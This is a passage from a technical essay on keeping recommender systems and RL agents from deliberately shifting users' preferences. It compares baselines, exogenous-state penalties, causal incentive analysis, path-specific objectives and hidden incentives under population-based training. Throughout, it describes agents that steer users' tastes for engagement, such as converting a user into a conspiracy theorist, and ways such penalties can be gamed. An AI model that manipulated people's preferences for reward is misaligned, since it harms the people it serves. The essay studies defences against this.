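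With weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ on the two distances, the recommender maximizes

$$\sum_t\mathbb E\big[x_t^\top u_t^\pi\big]-\nu_1D(u^\pi,u_0)-\nu_2D(u^\pi,u^{\text{rnd}}).$$

Inserting the definition of $D$ and collecting terms turns this into

$$\sum_t\mathbb E\big[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,x_t^\top u_t^\pi+\nu_1\,x_t^\top u_0+\nu_2\,x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big].$$

The recommender therefore maximizes a weighted sum of three engagement scores for the same items, one for the user as they are, one for the user as they were at the start, and one for the user as they would have been with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues gave the three scores equal weight ($\nu_1=\nu_2=\tfrac13$). If $\nu_1+\nu_2>1$, the recommender gains from showing people things they currently dislike.

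In this form, the objective for any given items is still higher when the user's actual preferences move closer to them. The penalty only cuts the gain from such a move to a third. It works indirectly, by lowering the objective when the system shows items that the user would not have liked at the start or after a period with the random feed.

### The simulation

Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Preferences and items were directions on a circle, and users' preferences started at around 130 degrees. At each step users mostly kept their preferences, but also moved towards ones they expected the coming slates to satisfy. This rule is adapted from an economic model in which people choose convenient preferences. Carroll and colleagues also made users choose most consistently when their preferences were near 80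 or 270 degrees, especially 270. Recommenders get more engagement from consistent users, so they have an incentive to move users' preferences towards those directions.

The networks learned from a dataset of 10,000 simulated histories, each ten steps long, with a quarter of them set aside for testing. Carroll and colleagues trained two kinds of recommender, a myopic one that considers only the current step and one that uses reinforcement learning (RL) to maximize its long-run score. They first trained both under ideal conditions, with access to the simulated users' true dynamics. The scores were as follows (averages over 1,000 histories):

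| Engagement according to | Myopic, no penalty | RL, no penalty | Myopic, penalized | RL, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual preferences** | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| **Initial preferences** | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| **Natural preferences** | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| **Sum** | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the RL recommender got the most engagement by concentrating users in one region far from where they had started. With the random feed, users would have drifted towards the other region. The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 but reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight.

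In the same table, the RL recommender's signed distance from natural preferences is $7.49-(-1.09)=8.58$ without a penalty. With the penalty it falls to 0.71, and the distance from initial preferences falls to $5.28-6.21=-0.93$. The negative value means that users would have enjoyed the items they chose more if they had kept their original preferences, and the objective treats this as better than no shift at all.

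Carroll and colleagues then repeated the RL training with the learned model of users in place of the true one, as an operator would have to. The sum, evaluated under the true dynamics, was 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The penalty worked almost as well as under ideal conditions, which is encouraging. Estimates from the learned model, 7.17 and 15.15, also ranked the two recommenders correctly.

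The model's errors were uneven, however. For the unpenalized recommender, it estimated a distance of 5.01 from natural preferences when the true distance was 8.23, missing about 40% of the shift in the case that most needed a penalty. For the penalized recommender, it estimated 1.37 when the true distance was 1.05. A likely reason is that the training histories came from partly random policies, so they were good for predicting natural shifts but contained little sustained steering. In half of the histories, the recommender showed the random feed 80% of the time, and in the other half it drew at random from a set of more concentrated slates.

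The penalized recommenders were trained to maximize these sums, so a high sum shows that the training succeeded but is weak evidence that the penalty benefits users. Plots of the users' preferences are a partly separate check, and they show the penalized RL recommender's users staying closer to their initial and natural preferences. Experiments with simulated users can't show whether this is better for users.

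### A random feed also influences people

A random feed is neutral only in that it doesn't respond to the reader. The simulated users still drifted under it, from about 130 degrees towards 80, because with any feed they move towards the regions where people choose consistently. The penalty treats this drift as safe without evidence that it is. A real random feed would also reflect what publishers produce. If they write more political stories because last year's recommender promoted those stories, the recommender's influence becomes part of the baseline.

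Studies of language models have the same difficulty finding a neutral comparison. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to support their reasoning without recommending anything. The control group read a fixed text that combined considerations from the same three models. Immediately after the task, those who had chatted gave personal values such as achievement more priority relative to social ones than the control group did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI.

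Comparing with the control group removes the influence of the dilemma itself, but it also removes any influence that AI-written text had on everyone, leaving only the effect of chatting compared with reading. A penalty based on this comparison would not count a shift that the text and the chat both caused. It would count the whole difference between the groups if calculated right after the chat, but hardly any of it if calculated at the next task.

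*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with OpenAI of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose 11.6 percentage points in the personal group and 9.5 in the open-ended group, and fell 1.2 in the non-personal group. Personal conversations thus added 12.8 points compared with non-personal ones. Because all three groups used ChatGPT, this difference measures the effect of the topic, and the study can't show how preferences would have changed in a month without ChatGPT. The preferences are also self-reported.

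An earlier pair of experiments in the same work shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Participants talked with either an AI or a human stranger for five minutes about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Participants had also stated a choice beforehand, and the reported group sizes imply that about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group chose AI then. The share choosing AI rose by only about two points in the AI group and fell by about 17 in the human group, though these changes are approximate because the two questions were worded slightly differently. Most of the 25-point gap therefore seems to come from people who moved towards humans after talking to one. A penalty with human conversation as its baseline would count that movement as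 an effect of the AI.

### Initial preferences and growing up

The other baseline, initial preferences, doesn't require choosing a neutral policy, but it treats every lasting change as a departure. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people's priorities change throughout life. Adolescents are especially sensitive to novelty and social approval, and older adults care more about emotionally meaningful relationships. Under this baseline, a recommender that someone joined at fourteen would lose reward for serving their adult tastes instead of their teenage ones. Carroll and colleagues themselves call the baseline very crude and say they don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static.

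*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when a designer relies on it alone. In the paper's model, a person's reward function depends on their cognitive state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change $\theta$. In one example, an AI can expose a user named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure at +100. An agent that maximizes Bob's reward as he experiences it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because the later gains outweigh the first loss.

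Using Bob's initial reward function prevents this if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the agent keeps him one. If he loses interest, it exposes him to the theories again until his interest returns. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

### Natural preferences can still lead to influence

To avoid lock-in, a designer can evaluate the agent by the preferences people would have developed without it. The 2024 paper defines natural reward evolution as the distribution of $\theta$ over time under a policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ that does nothing. The corresponding objective is

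$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

in which $R_\theta$ is the reward function of a person in state $\theta$. Carroll and colleagues list the 2022 method among those that implicitly use a similar objective.

It can still reward influence, as they show with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it, and he would hate the life. The natural Derek, who never encounters the AI, would keep this ambition and never act on it. An agent that maximizes reward according to the natural Derek's preferences therefore encourages the actual Derek to become a poet. His preferences then change, and he dislikes every day of his new life. The 2022 objective would also count the actual Derek's dislike, but with equal weights it would count his ambition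 twice, as both his initial and his natural preference.

The designer could instead forbid influence altogether by requiring the distribution of $\theta$ to be exactly the same as under $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the only optimal policy is then to do nothing.

### Welcome and unwelcome changes

Neither version of the natural baseline lets an agent help someone become better than they would have been alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that this kind of influence may be the main purpose of a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot. Natural change can also be unwelcome. A reader might become absorbed in conspiracy theories through friends. A feed that offered a way out would be penalized for departing from the baseline, while one that left the reader alone, or encouraged the same change at the same pace, would not.

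Carroll and colleagues propose a criterion that allows some influence. A policy qualifies if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. The designer then picks a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy beats under some of these reward functions without doing worse under others. This permits a change that the person would endorse both before and after it. Bob's two possible selves disagree, so only inaction qualifies in his case. Kanwal and Tran object that the criterion would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They would limit how far the person's preferences may diverge from what they would be under a reference policy suited to the context. For a tutoring system, the reference could be a human tutor.

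A human tutor is a more sensible comparison for a tutoring system than random lessons, but the choice depends on a view of what good teaching does to people. The 2024 paper gives a reason to think designers can't avoid such judgements. It shows that telling a different story about the same mathematical example can make the influence seem desirable. The probabilities and rewards stay the same, so no distance computed from them could distinguish the good case from the bad one.

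Several writers judge a change in people's views by how it came about. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should take account of changed moral judgements if people have been working out what they think, and may ignore illegitimate changes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates changes due to learning or reasoning from changes due to drift or deliberate choice. Learning leaves people better informed, which is a reason to prefer their later views, whereas after drift neither the earlier nor the later preferences are better informed. A natural baseline exempts both learning and drift if they would have happened anyway, and penalizes both if the agent caused them.

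Another option is to ask people what they want. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) objects to treating every significant change in preference as manipulation. It suggests that Meta could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommenders take the answer into account. This standard doesn't require an estimate of natural preferences, but it is less useful when the system has already influenced what people say they want.

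### Readers whom earlier feeds have shaped

Readers have often used recommenders for years before an operator introduces a penalty. If the news app adopts the 2022 method after its year of promoting politics, readers' initial preference is a 35% politics share. With this baseline, as with a refitted reward, the taste that promotion created counts as normal. The natural baseline corrects this only if the taste would fade under a random feed. If the taste has become a lasting habit, the natural preference is also 35%.

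Carroll and colleagues recognize the problem, which is one reason their method estimates what users were like at the start of their recorded history. With complete logs, the news app could in principle compare its readers with how they would have developed since the day they joined. But the logs contain little information about how other apps affected readers before then, and the estimates are less reliable. When Carroll and colleagues used the network to predict how users' preferences would have developed from the start under the random feed, it generally did somewhat worse than on their other prediction tasks. They attribute this partly to errors in the estimated starting point and partly to the difference between the random feed and the policies in the training data. A real app's past recommenders would probably differ from a random feed much more than those policies did.

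## Penalizing only the features the agent can affect

A penalty can exempt some changes without an estimate of what would have happened under another feed. For example, a news app can't move the date of a general election, so its penalty can ignore changes in the political calendar. A designer could sort all the features of the world this way and penalize the agent only for changes in those it can affect. Dietterich and colleagues used a formal version of this split to remove exogenous terms from a reward. They and later researchers built their methods to make agents learn faster, so using the split in a novelty penalty extends that work.

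### The split and its one-way rule

From here on, $x$ stands for the exogenous part of the state, earlier called $u$, and $e$ for the endogenous part, earlier called $z$. The split then requires

$$P(x',e'\mid x,e,a)=P(x'\mid x)\,P(e'\mid x,e,x',a).$$

The only change from the earlier formula is the $x'$ in the second factor, which lets this morning's news affect this morning's clicks. Influence still runs only from $x$ to $e$.

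The rule also applies to indirect influence. If the feed changes readers' interests and those interests change which stories publishers write, the supply of stories belongs in $e$.

### Learning the split from data

Sometimes a designer can simply list the exogenous variables. Where that isn't possible, Dietterich and colleagues find them in four steps:

1. An agent explores and records each state, action, reward and next state. A state is a list of $d$ numbers.
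2. The method searches for weighted sums of these numbers whose next values depend only on their own present values. Ideally, the conditional mutual information $I(x';[e,a]\mid x)$ would be zero, which means that $e$ and the action add nothing to a prediction of $x'$ from $x$. Since this is hard to optimize, the method uses a partial correlation coefficient, which captures only linear relations, and accepts values below 0.05.
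3. It looks for the largest exogenous part that passes. The Global algorithm first tries all $d$ dimensions, then $d-1$, and stops at the first success. The faster Stepwise algorithm adds one component at a time. It picks the component whose next value is least related to the action, and keeps it only if it also passes the test with $e$ included.
4. A linear regression predicts the reward from $x$, and from then on the agent learns from the part of the reward that the regression leaves unexplained.

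The second check in the Stepwise algorithm is meant to detect indirect effects. Promoting politics this week may have no direct effect on next week's newspaper subscriptions, but it may make people more interested in politics, which leads them to subscribe later. A test against the action alone could classify subscriptions as exogenous, but the test that includes $e$ can show that they depend on interests, which the feed affects.

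Dietterich and colleagues tried both algorithms on a simulated mobile phone network built from five days of hourly data on 105 cells. The agent set the signal level at which phones may switch to another frequency band. With the split learned by either algorithm, the agent reached its final performance in 165 steps. An agent that learned from the full reward had made 73% of that improvement by then and needed another 90 steps for the rest. In an artificial system with 15 exogenous and 15 endogenous variables mixed together, agents using either algorithm again learned much faster, though none of the agents trained long enough to find the best policy.

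Dietterich and colleagues designed a third test, with two variables, so that removing the exogenous reward would slow learning. It did slow an agent that knew the true split, but agents with learned splits kept up with the full-reward agent. The researchers concluded that the algorithms had discovered additional exogenous state. In the system's equations, however, only one variable evolves independently, and any mixture that includes the other responds to the action. More likely, the algorithms accepted a component that the agent affects slightly, or the regression removed some reward that was only correlated with $x$. Neither error matters much if the aim is to learn faster, but in a penalty the first would exempt something the agent influences.

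### Later work on exogenous state

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that observes many features but can control only a few. For instance, a person walking along a forest trail sees birds whose flight is irrelevant to the walk. If there are $d$ features with $S$ possible values each, and at most $k$ are controllable, the number of trials the paper's algorithm needs grows polynomially with $S^k$ but only logarithmically with $d$. For 100 yes-or-no features of which five are controllable, $S^k$ is 32, whereas the full state space has about $10^{30}$ states. The algorithm builds up a set of features that it can certify as endogenous and that is large enough for exploring, so it does not have to identify every endogenous feature.

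Their definition of "exogenous" is too narrow for a penalty because it requires that exogenous features influence neither the endogenous features nor the reward. An election changes what readers click on, so it would count as endogenous even though no feed can affect it. A penalty on everything endogenous would then include the election. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026), which applies a related model to learning from video, similarly treats the endogenous state as the minimum information necessary for control. But a feature can be important for the agent's task even if the agent cannot change it.

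In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) split the state so that the exogenous part $x$ may influence everything else. They assume the agent already knows how the endogenous part $e$ responds to its actions, so it only has to learn how $x$ changes. It can learn this by observation because its actions don't affect $x$. Their bound on the reward lost during learning has a leading term proportional to $\sqrt{S_x}$, where $S_x$ is the number of exogenous states. The bound for a standard method has $\sqrt{S_xS_eA}$ instead, where $S_e$ is the number of endogenous states and $A$ the number of actions. With 100 endogenous states and four actions, the leading term is 20 times smaller. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) gives inventory control as an example, with customer demand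 as $x$ and stock on hand as $e$.

When such a split holds, a designer can also test a policy on stored records of the outside process, as *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) describes. This amounts to the same-date comparison, because the designer can replay the same demand or the same election with a different policy. The test requires a known rule for how $e$ responds. That rule is mostly arithmetic for warehouse stock, but the operator of a news feed doesn't know how readers respond.

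### From the split to a penalty

Let $P$ be the present distribution of $x$ and $e$ under the agent's policy, and $Q$ the reference distribution. Each joint probability is the probability of $x$ times that of $e$ given $x$, so

$$\log\frac{P(x,e)}{Q(x,e)}=\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}+\log\frac{P(e\mid x)}{Q(e\mid x)}.$$

Averaging over the present distribution gives the chain rule for KL divergence in its general form:

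$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_x\|Q_x)+\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{e\mid x}\,\|\,Q_{e\mid x})\big].$$

The first term measures how unusual the outside conditions are. The second measures how far the endogenous features are from what the reference data contain under the same outside conditions. The conditional penalty drops the first term and keeps the second:

$$\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{e\mid x}\,\|\,Q_{e\mid x})\big].$$

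For the news app, let $x$ record whether an election campaign is under way. Suppose one week in twenty of the training logs fell in a campaign. Readers spent 24% of their time on politics in those weeks and 20% in the others, under a feed that did not promote it. Now every week falls in a campaign and the share is 35%. The first term is $\log 20\approx3.0$. The second term, the conditional penalty, compares 35% with 24% and is about 0.030. A penalty that did not condition on the campaign would compare 35% with 20% and be 0.061. If the feed had not promoted politics, the share would have been 24% and the conditional penalty zero. Hiding election news to push readers back to 20% would raise the conditional penalty from zero to about 0.005.

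A designer can drop the first term without changing which policy is best, because this outside term is the same for every policy. Dropping it also keeps outside change from counting toward a cap on the penalty. The second term, which compares campaign weeks with earlier campaign weeks, provides the protection against interference. Distances that do not add in this way, such as chi-squared, have no separate outside term to drop, but a designer can average the conditional distances directly.

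To estimate the penalty, an operator could train two discriminators like those Laidlaw and colleagues used for occupancy measures. One would distinguish present data from reference data using both $x$ and $e$, and the other would use $x$ alone. Subtracting the second discriminator's log-ratio from the first's leaves the log-ratio of $e$ given $x$.

Readers may stay interested in politics for some weeks after an election, so $x$ should include recent outside events as well as current ones. *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* does this by defining $x$ as a fixed-length history of outside observations. But the penalty should not condition on readers' earlier interests. If it did, it would compare readers who became interested in politics last month with reference readers who were already interested, and a gradual change in interests would add very little to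 the penalty at any step.

### A close relative in monitoring

Engineers use a similar calculation to monitor deployed models. A drift detector raises an alarm when recent data differ from the training data. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes an image classifier trained on animals photographed by day and by night. An ordinary detector would raise an alarm every night, because a batch of night images never looks like the full training set. Making it less sensitive would also hide changes that matter. The paper's detector lets the operator name a context, such as the time of day, that may change freely. It compares recent data with training data given the same context, then averages the difference over the contexts that occur in deployment. It can therefore raise an alarm for owls at noon without raising one for owls at night.

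This average has the same form as the conditional penalty, with a different distance. The work is evidence that the comparison is practical for monitoring, where no agent is trying to make the measured difference small. The method leaves the choice of context to the operator and doesn't require the context to be exogenous. Cobb and Van Looveren suggest the model's own predictions as one possible context. That makes sense for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but a penalty conditioned on the agent's output would exempt changes the output caused. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) found little work on letting users specify which changes a detector should ignore.

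### Outside conditions without a precedent

The conditional penalty needs reference data for the current outside conditions. Cobb and Van Looveren state this explicitly as the overlap assumption, which requires a context to have some chance of appearing in both the reference and the deployment data. A news app trained between elections has no reference data for campaign weeks. The exact date can't serve as $x$ for the same reason, so the designer has to use something that recurs, such as the stage of the electoral cycle.

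The designer could fall back on the most similar conditions in the logs. Suppose the closest match is a local campaign in which readers spent 24% of their time on politics, and the present national campaign would have brought them to 28% without promotion. The penalty then includes four percentage points of exogenous shift, and the feed can again lower it by hiding election news. The designer could instead switch off the penalty whenever the logs contain no precedent. The agent would then be unrestrained during a first pandemic or a constitutional crisis, when a reward designed for ordinary times is also least reliable.

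### Features that past policies never moved

Logged data can show that a feature did not respond to the actions taken, but not that no action could affect it. Efroni and colleagues point out that an agent may have a large effect on a feature only in a state that takes deliberate planning to reach. Testing features before exploring therefore doesn't work, so their algorithm does both together. Dietterich and colleagues leave open how best to explore when learning which features are exogenous. An agent can try everything in a simulator, but an operator can't reasonably try to swing a local election to find out whether the feed can do so.

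Small effects are also hard to detect. Efroni and colleagues note that certifying a feature as exogenous can take an impractical amount of data if the agent's influence on it is slight. Suppose promotion adds 0.03 percentage points a day to the share of politics, or 11 points over a year, while the daily share varies by about 5 points for other reasons. If the operator promotes politics on a random half of the days, the correlation between today's promotion and tomorrow's share is about 0.003. The coefficient in Dietterich and colleagues' test is roughly the square of that correlation, 0.00001, far below their threshold of 0.05. Distinguishing such a correlation from zero takes about 440,000 independent observations. The many readers of a large app don't each provide an independent observation, because a big news story affects them all on the same day.

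A linear test can also miss large effects. If promotion moves left-leaning readers further left and equally many right-leaning readers further right by the same amount, the average effect is zero. The test could then classify political leaning as exogenous even though the feed is polarizing its readers.

If $x$ wrongly includes a feature the agent can affect, the agent's change to that feature goes unpenalized, and the agent can also choose the conditions for the comparison. Suppose the designer detects campaigns by counting the political stories that publishers produce, and publishers write more of them when the feed promotes politics. In a quiet week, a rise in the share from 20% to 24% should be penalized. But if promotion has produced enough stories for the week to count as a campaign week, the baseline is also 24% and the penalty is zero. The dropped term now differs between policies,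 so dropping it removes a penalty that would have discouraged the agent from promoting politics in this way.

### Agents that outgrow the split

Whether a feature is exogenous depends on the agent as well as the feature. Maran and colleagues treat share prices as exogenous for a retail investor, whose trades are too small to move them, but a large fund's trades do move prices. Maran and colleagues mention that a model can account for this market impact by changing the reward while leaving the price process independent of the agent. This preserves the split between exogenous and agent-controlled features for learning, but a penalty based on that split would still exempt the price, even though the fund was moving it.

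Their other main example is a reservoir, where the natural inflow is exogenous and the operator controls the water level. They count evaporation as part of the net inflow, but evaporation depends on the water's surface area, which can change with the level. They note that the split therefore holds only when the walls are nearly vertical and there is little evaporation. For the same operator, net inflow could be exogenous at one reservoir and endogenous at another.

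A news app with one percent of a country's readers has little influence on which subjects politicians talk about. It may have a lot if it reaches half the readers or uses a recommender that plans months ahead. A test run on logs from before the app grew or the recommender improved would still classify the national agenda as exogenous. An operator would have to repeat the test after each large increase in reach or capability, and exempting the agenda from the penalty would be unreliable until enough new data had come in.

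### Outside causes of features the agent can affect

The share of politics belongs in $e$ because the feed can change it, but other things change it too. The conditional penalty exempts only the outside influences included in $x$. Suppose a popular television drama about parliament would have raised the share to 27% during the campaign without any promotion. The logs don't cover television, so the penalty compares 35% with 24% and counts 11 points, though the feed caused only eight. A feed that promoted nothing would be penalized for three points and could avoid the penalty by steering readers away from politics. The mix of users has the same problem, since some people leave for outside reasons and others because of the service.

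The operator can add television programmes, wars, strikes, school holidays and the behaviour of rival apps to $x$. Each addition removes one source of error but leaves fewer reference days that match. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and three years of logs contain about 1,100 days, so many combinations would have no reference day and most of the others would have only one or two.

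## Removing the incentive to cause a shift

Every penalty described so far depends on measuring how much of a shift the agent caused. A designer can instead leave the shift unpenalized and change the reward so that the agent gains nothing by causing it. A feed that isn't rewarded for the extra clicks from a new taste for politics has no incentive to create that taste, regardless of how much of this year's 15 points came from the election.

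A penalty on agent-caused shift reduces the feed's reward when it changes its readers, even by accident. A penalty that compares readers with last year's readers gives the feed an incentive to prevent change, including change caused by an election. Removing the incentive to cause a shift has neither effect. The feed may still change readers as a side effect of showing them stories they like, without being penalized, and it has no incentive to keep their interests fixed. Krueger and colleagues stress that a learner with no incentive to change people's preferences differs from one with an incentive to preserve them.

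### Incentives in a causal diagram

A designer can look for such incentives before training anything. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows stand for causal influence and the agent's decision and its utility have special nodes. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. A version for the news app looks like this:

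```
election ---> readers' interests ---> clicks (utility)
                      ^                  ^
                      |                  |
              stories (decision) --------+
```

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a way to raise its reward. To test for one, we suppose that the variable takes the value it would have had under some other decision, while everything else stays as the best decision leaves it. If $U$ is the utility, $X$ the variable, $d$ the other decision and $o$ what the agent observes before deciding, the incentive exists when every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

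$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[U_{X_d}\mid o\big]\;\neq\;\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[U\mid o\big].$$

Suppose a reader clicks on five stories a day in a mixed feed. In a feed of political opinion, the same reader would click on only three at first, but on eight after developing a taste for it. The best policy is to show political opinion and get eight clicks a day. If the reader's interests were instead those the mixed feed would have produced, the same opinion pieces would get three. Because these click counts differ, the feed has an instrumental control incentive on the reader's interests.

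The diagram is a quicker way to check for this incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that an incentive on $X$ is possible exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the utility. Such a path leads from stories through interests to clicks. No arrow leads from stories to the election, so the feed can't have this incentive on the election, however many clicks an election brings. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defined an earlier concept, the "intervention incentive", on anything the agent would benefit from controlling, which would include the election. The later concept is more useful for attribution because it excludes everything exogenous.

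A path in the diagram shows that an incentive may exist, but not how strong it is. To draw the diagram, the designer has to know what influences what. The test also concerns optimal policies in general, regardless of what led a particular system to its policy. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) treats an agent's reasons for choosing its policy separately, as intention, but shows that the same paths in the diagram are relevant to both incentives and intention.

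To remove the incentive, the designer has to make sure that changing the user's preferences doesn't affect the reward, while choosing posts the user already likes still does. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. This model has to predict what the user would click on if the recommender hadn't changed them. If it learned from ordinary logs that people click on political posts after a week of seeing them, the incentive would return. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the system showed that post on its own.

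### The path-specific objective

In longer tasks, the agent's early actions affect later ones, so cutting the path is harder. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a general method. They call a part of the world delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are an example, since a designer may be unable to rank them or may think it wrong to try. Another example is the program that computes the agent's reward. A designer could penalize the agent for tampering with it, but the altered program might no longer apply the penalty.

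Leaving beliefs out of the reward doesn't make them safe, because beliefs affect clicks and the reward counts clicks. Farquhar and colleagues therefore divide the state into a robust part $s$ and a delicate part $z$. They evaluate each action $a$ as if the delicate part had followed the course it would have taken under a default action $\bar a$. In simplified notation, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0} r\big(s^{a}_{t+k},\,z^{\bar a}_{t+k}\big)\Big].$$

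The calculation has four steps:

1. Starting from the delicate state as it is now, forecast how it would develop under the default.
2. Simulate each possible action, followed by the agent's usual policy, with the delicate state set to the forecast throughout.
3. Take the action with the highest simulated return.
4. At the next decision, make a new forecast from the delicate state as it has actually become.

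Farquhar and colleagues suggest three kinds of forecast. The most principled is a policy baseline, which simulates a trusted policy. If that is too difficult, a state baseline applies a rule for how the delicate state tends to change. The simplest is a fixed state, which assumes no change. The forecast must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the agent will again have an incentive to cause a shift.

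Suppose the mixed feed in the example is the default. Political opinion now scores three clicks instead of eight, so the mixed feed scores higher, with five. If an election is about to make readers more interested in politics, a policy baseline includes that rise, and political stories score higher. The feed can then respond to the election without a penalty, but it gets no credit for interest it creates.

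### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short way is blocked by a person, whose position is the delicate state. The agent has three actions:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| **Long way** | Reward 1, task ends | Reward 1, task ends |
| **Short way** | Nothing happens | Reward 10, task ends |
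| **Barge** | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, for a total reward of 10. With a fixed state, the path-specific calculation treats the person as still on the path whatever the agent does. Pushing the person therefore doesn't open the short way, so the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1.

A penalty for barging would also work here if it were larger than 9, the difference between the two routes. But the designer would have to know in advance that barging is the problem and set the penalty high enough. This is easy for a person in a river and much harder for changes in political beliefs.

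If the person has left the path for some other reason, the calculation starts from the person's new position, and the agent takes the short way and earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that acted at random 10% of the time. It sometimes barged by accident and then took the short way because the person was no longer blocking it. It averaged 0.9 on a score that deducts 11 for barging, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent.

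The choice of forecast matters if the person is about to walk away, because the agent can plan for an exogenous change only if its forecast includes that change. A forecast that holds the state fixed keeps the person on the path, so the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1. With a policy baseline that predicts the person's departure, the agent can try the short way, make no progress, and try again a moment later for a reward of 10.

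Neither agent distinguishes an outside change from its own past accident, because both start from the current state of the world. If the news app adopted this objective after its year of promoting politics, readers' 35% share would count as normal, as it does when initial preferences are the baseline, but the feed would gain nothing by pushing readers further.

### When selection exposes an incentive

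A simpler way to remove the incentive might be to train a short-sighted learner. A learner that considers only the present step gains nothing by changing the data it will see later. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to cause a shift hidden when the shift would improve the learner's long-run performance but the learner behaves as if it would not. They built two small "unit tests" to find out when an incentive stays hidden.

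In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. However, guessing more than 0.5 for one makes the other zero at the next step. This guess adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error but removes the other number's entire variance from the next step's error. A learner passes if it guesses zero for both.

In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but loses one point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. A short-sighted agent defects, so defecting passes the test.

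Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The learners often failed when populations were large and copying was frequent, although each was as short-sighted as before. Selection favours learners with high scores at the end of an interval, including those whose earlier actions made their later steps easier.

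Failures occurred even when the training procedure copied agents after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues trace what happens when one of five cooperating agents switches to defecting. It gains half a point, and the procedure copies it over another agent. In the next round, the original loses half a point, but the copy gains half a point because the agent it replaced had just cooperated. We can work out from the reward table that both defectors lose half a point in the third round while the cooperators get zero, so the procedure starts replacing defectors with cooperators.

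Short-sightedness can also fail without selection. Krueger and colleagues found that a Q-learning agent set to ignore all future rewards still cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs from a particular starting point. Because the agent seldom changed its move, most of the rounds in which it cooperated came after rounds in which it had also cooperated, and this made cooperation look better than it was.

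These results are relevant to how companies choose recommenders. An operator might run several versions of a feed for months and keep the one with the most clicks. This selects recommenders in much the same way, even if each version learns only from immediate clicks.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from a learner's sacrifice goes to another learner. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without selection. It was less effective with a population of ten and copying after every step, where agents in the second test still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

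### Interest drift in a simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts what that user will click on and puts an article in the top position. The user then clicks on something according to their interests. If $W_{x,\hat y}$ is the interest of user type $x$ in articles of the type shown on top, it changes by

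$$W_{x,\hat y}\;\leftarrow\;W_{x,\hat y}+0.003,$$

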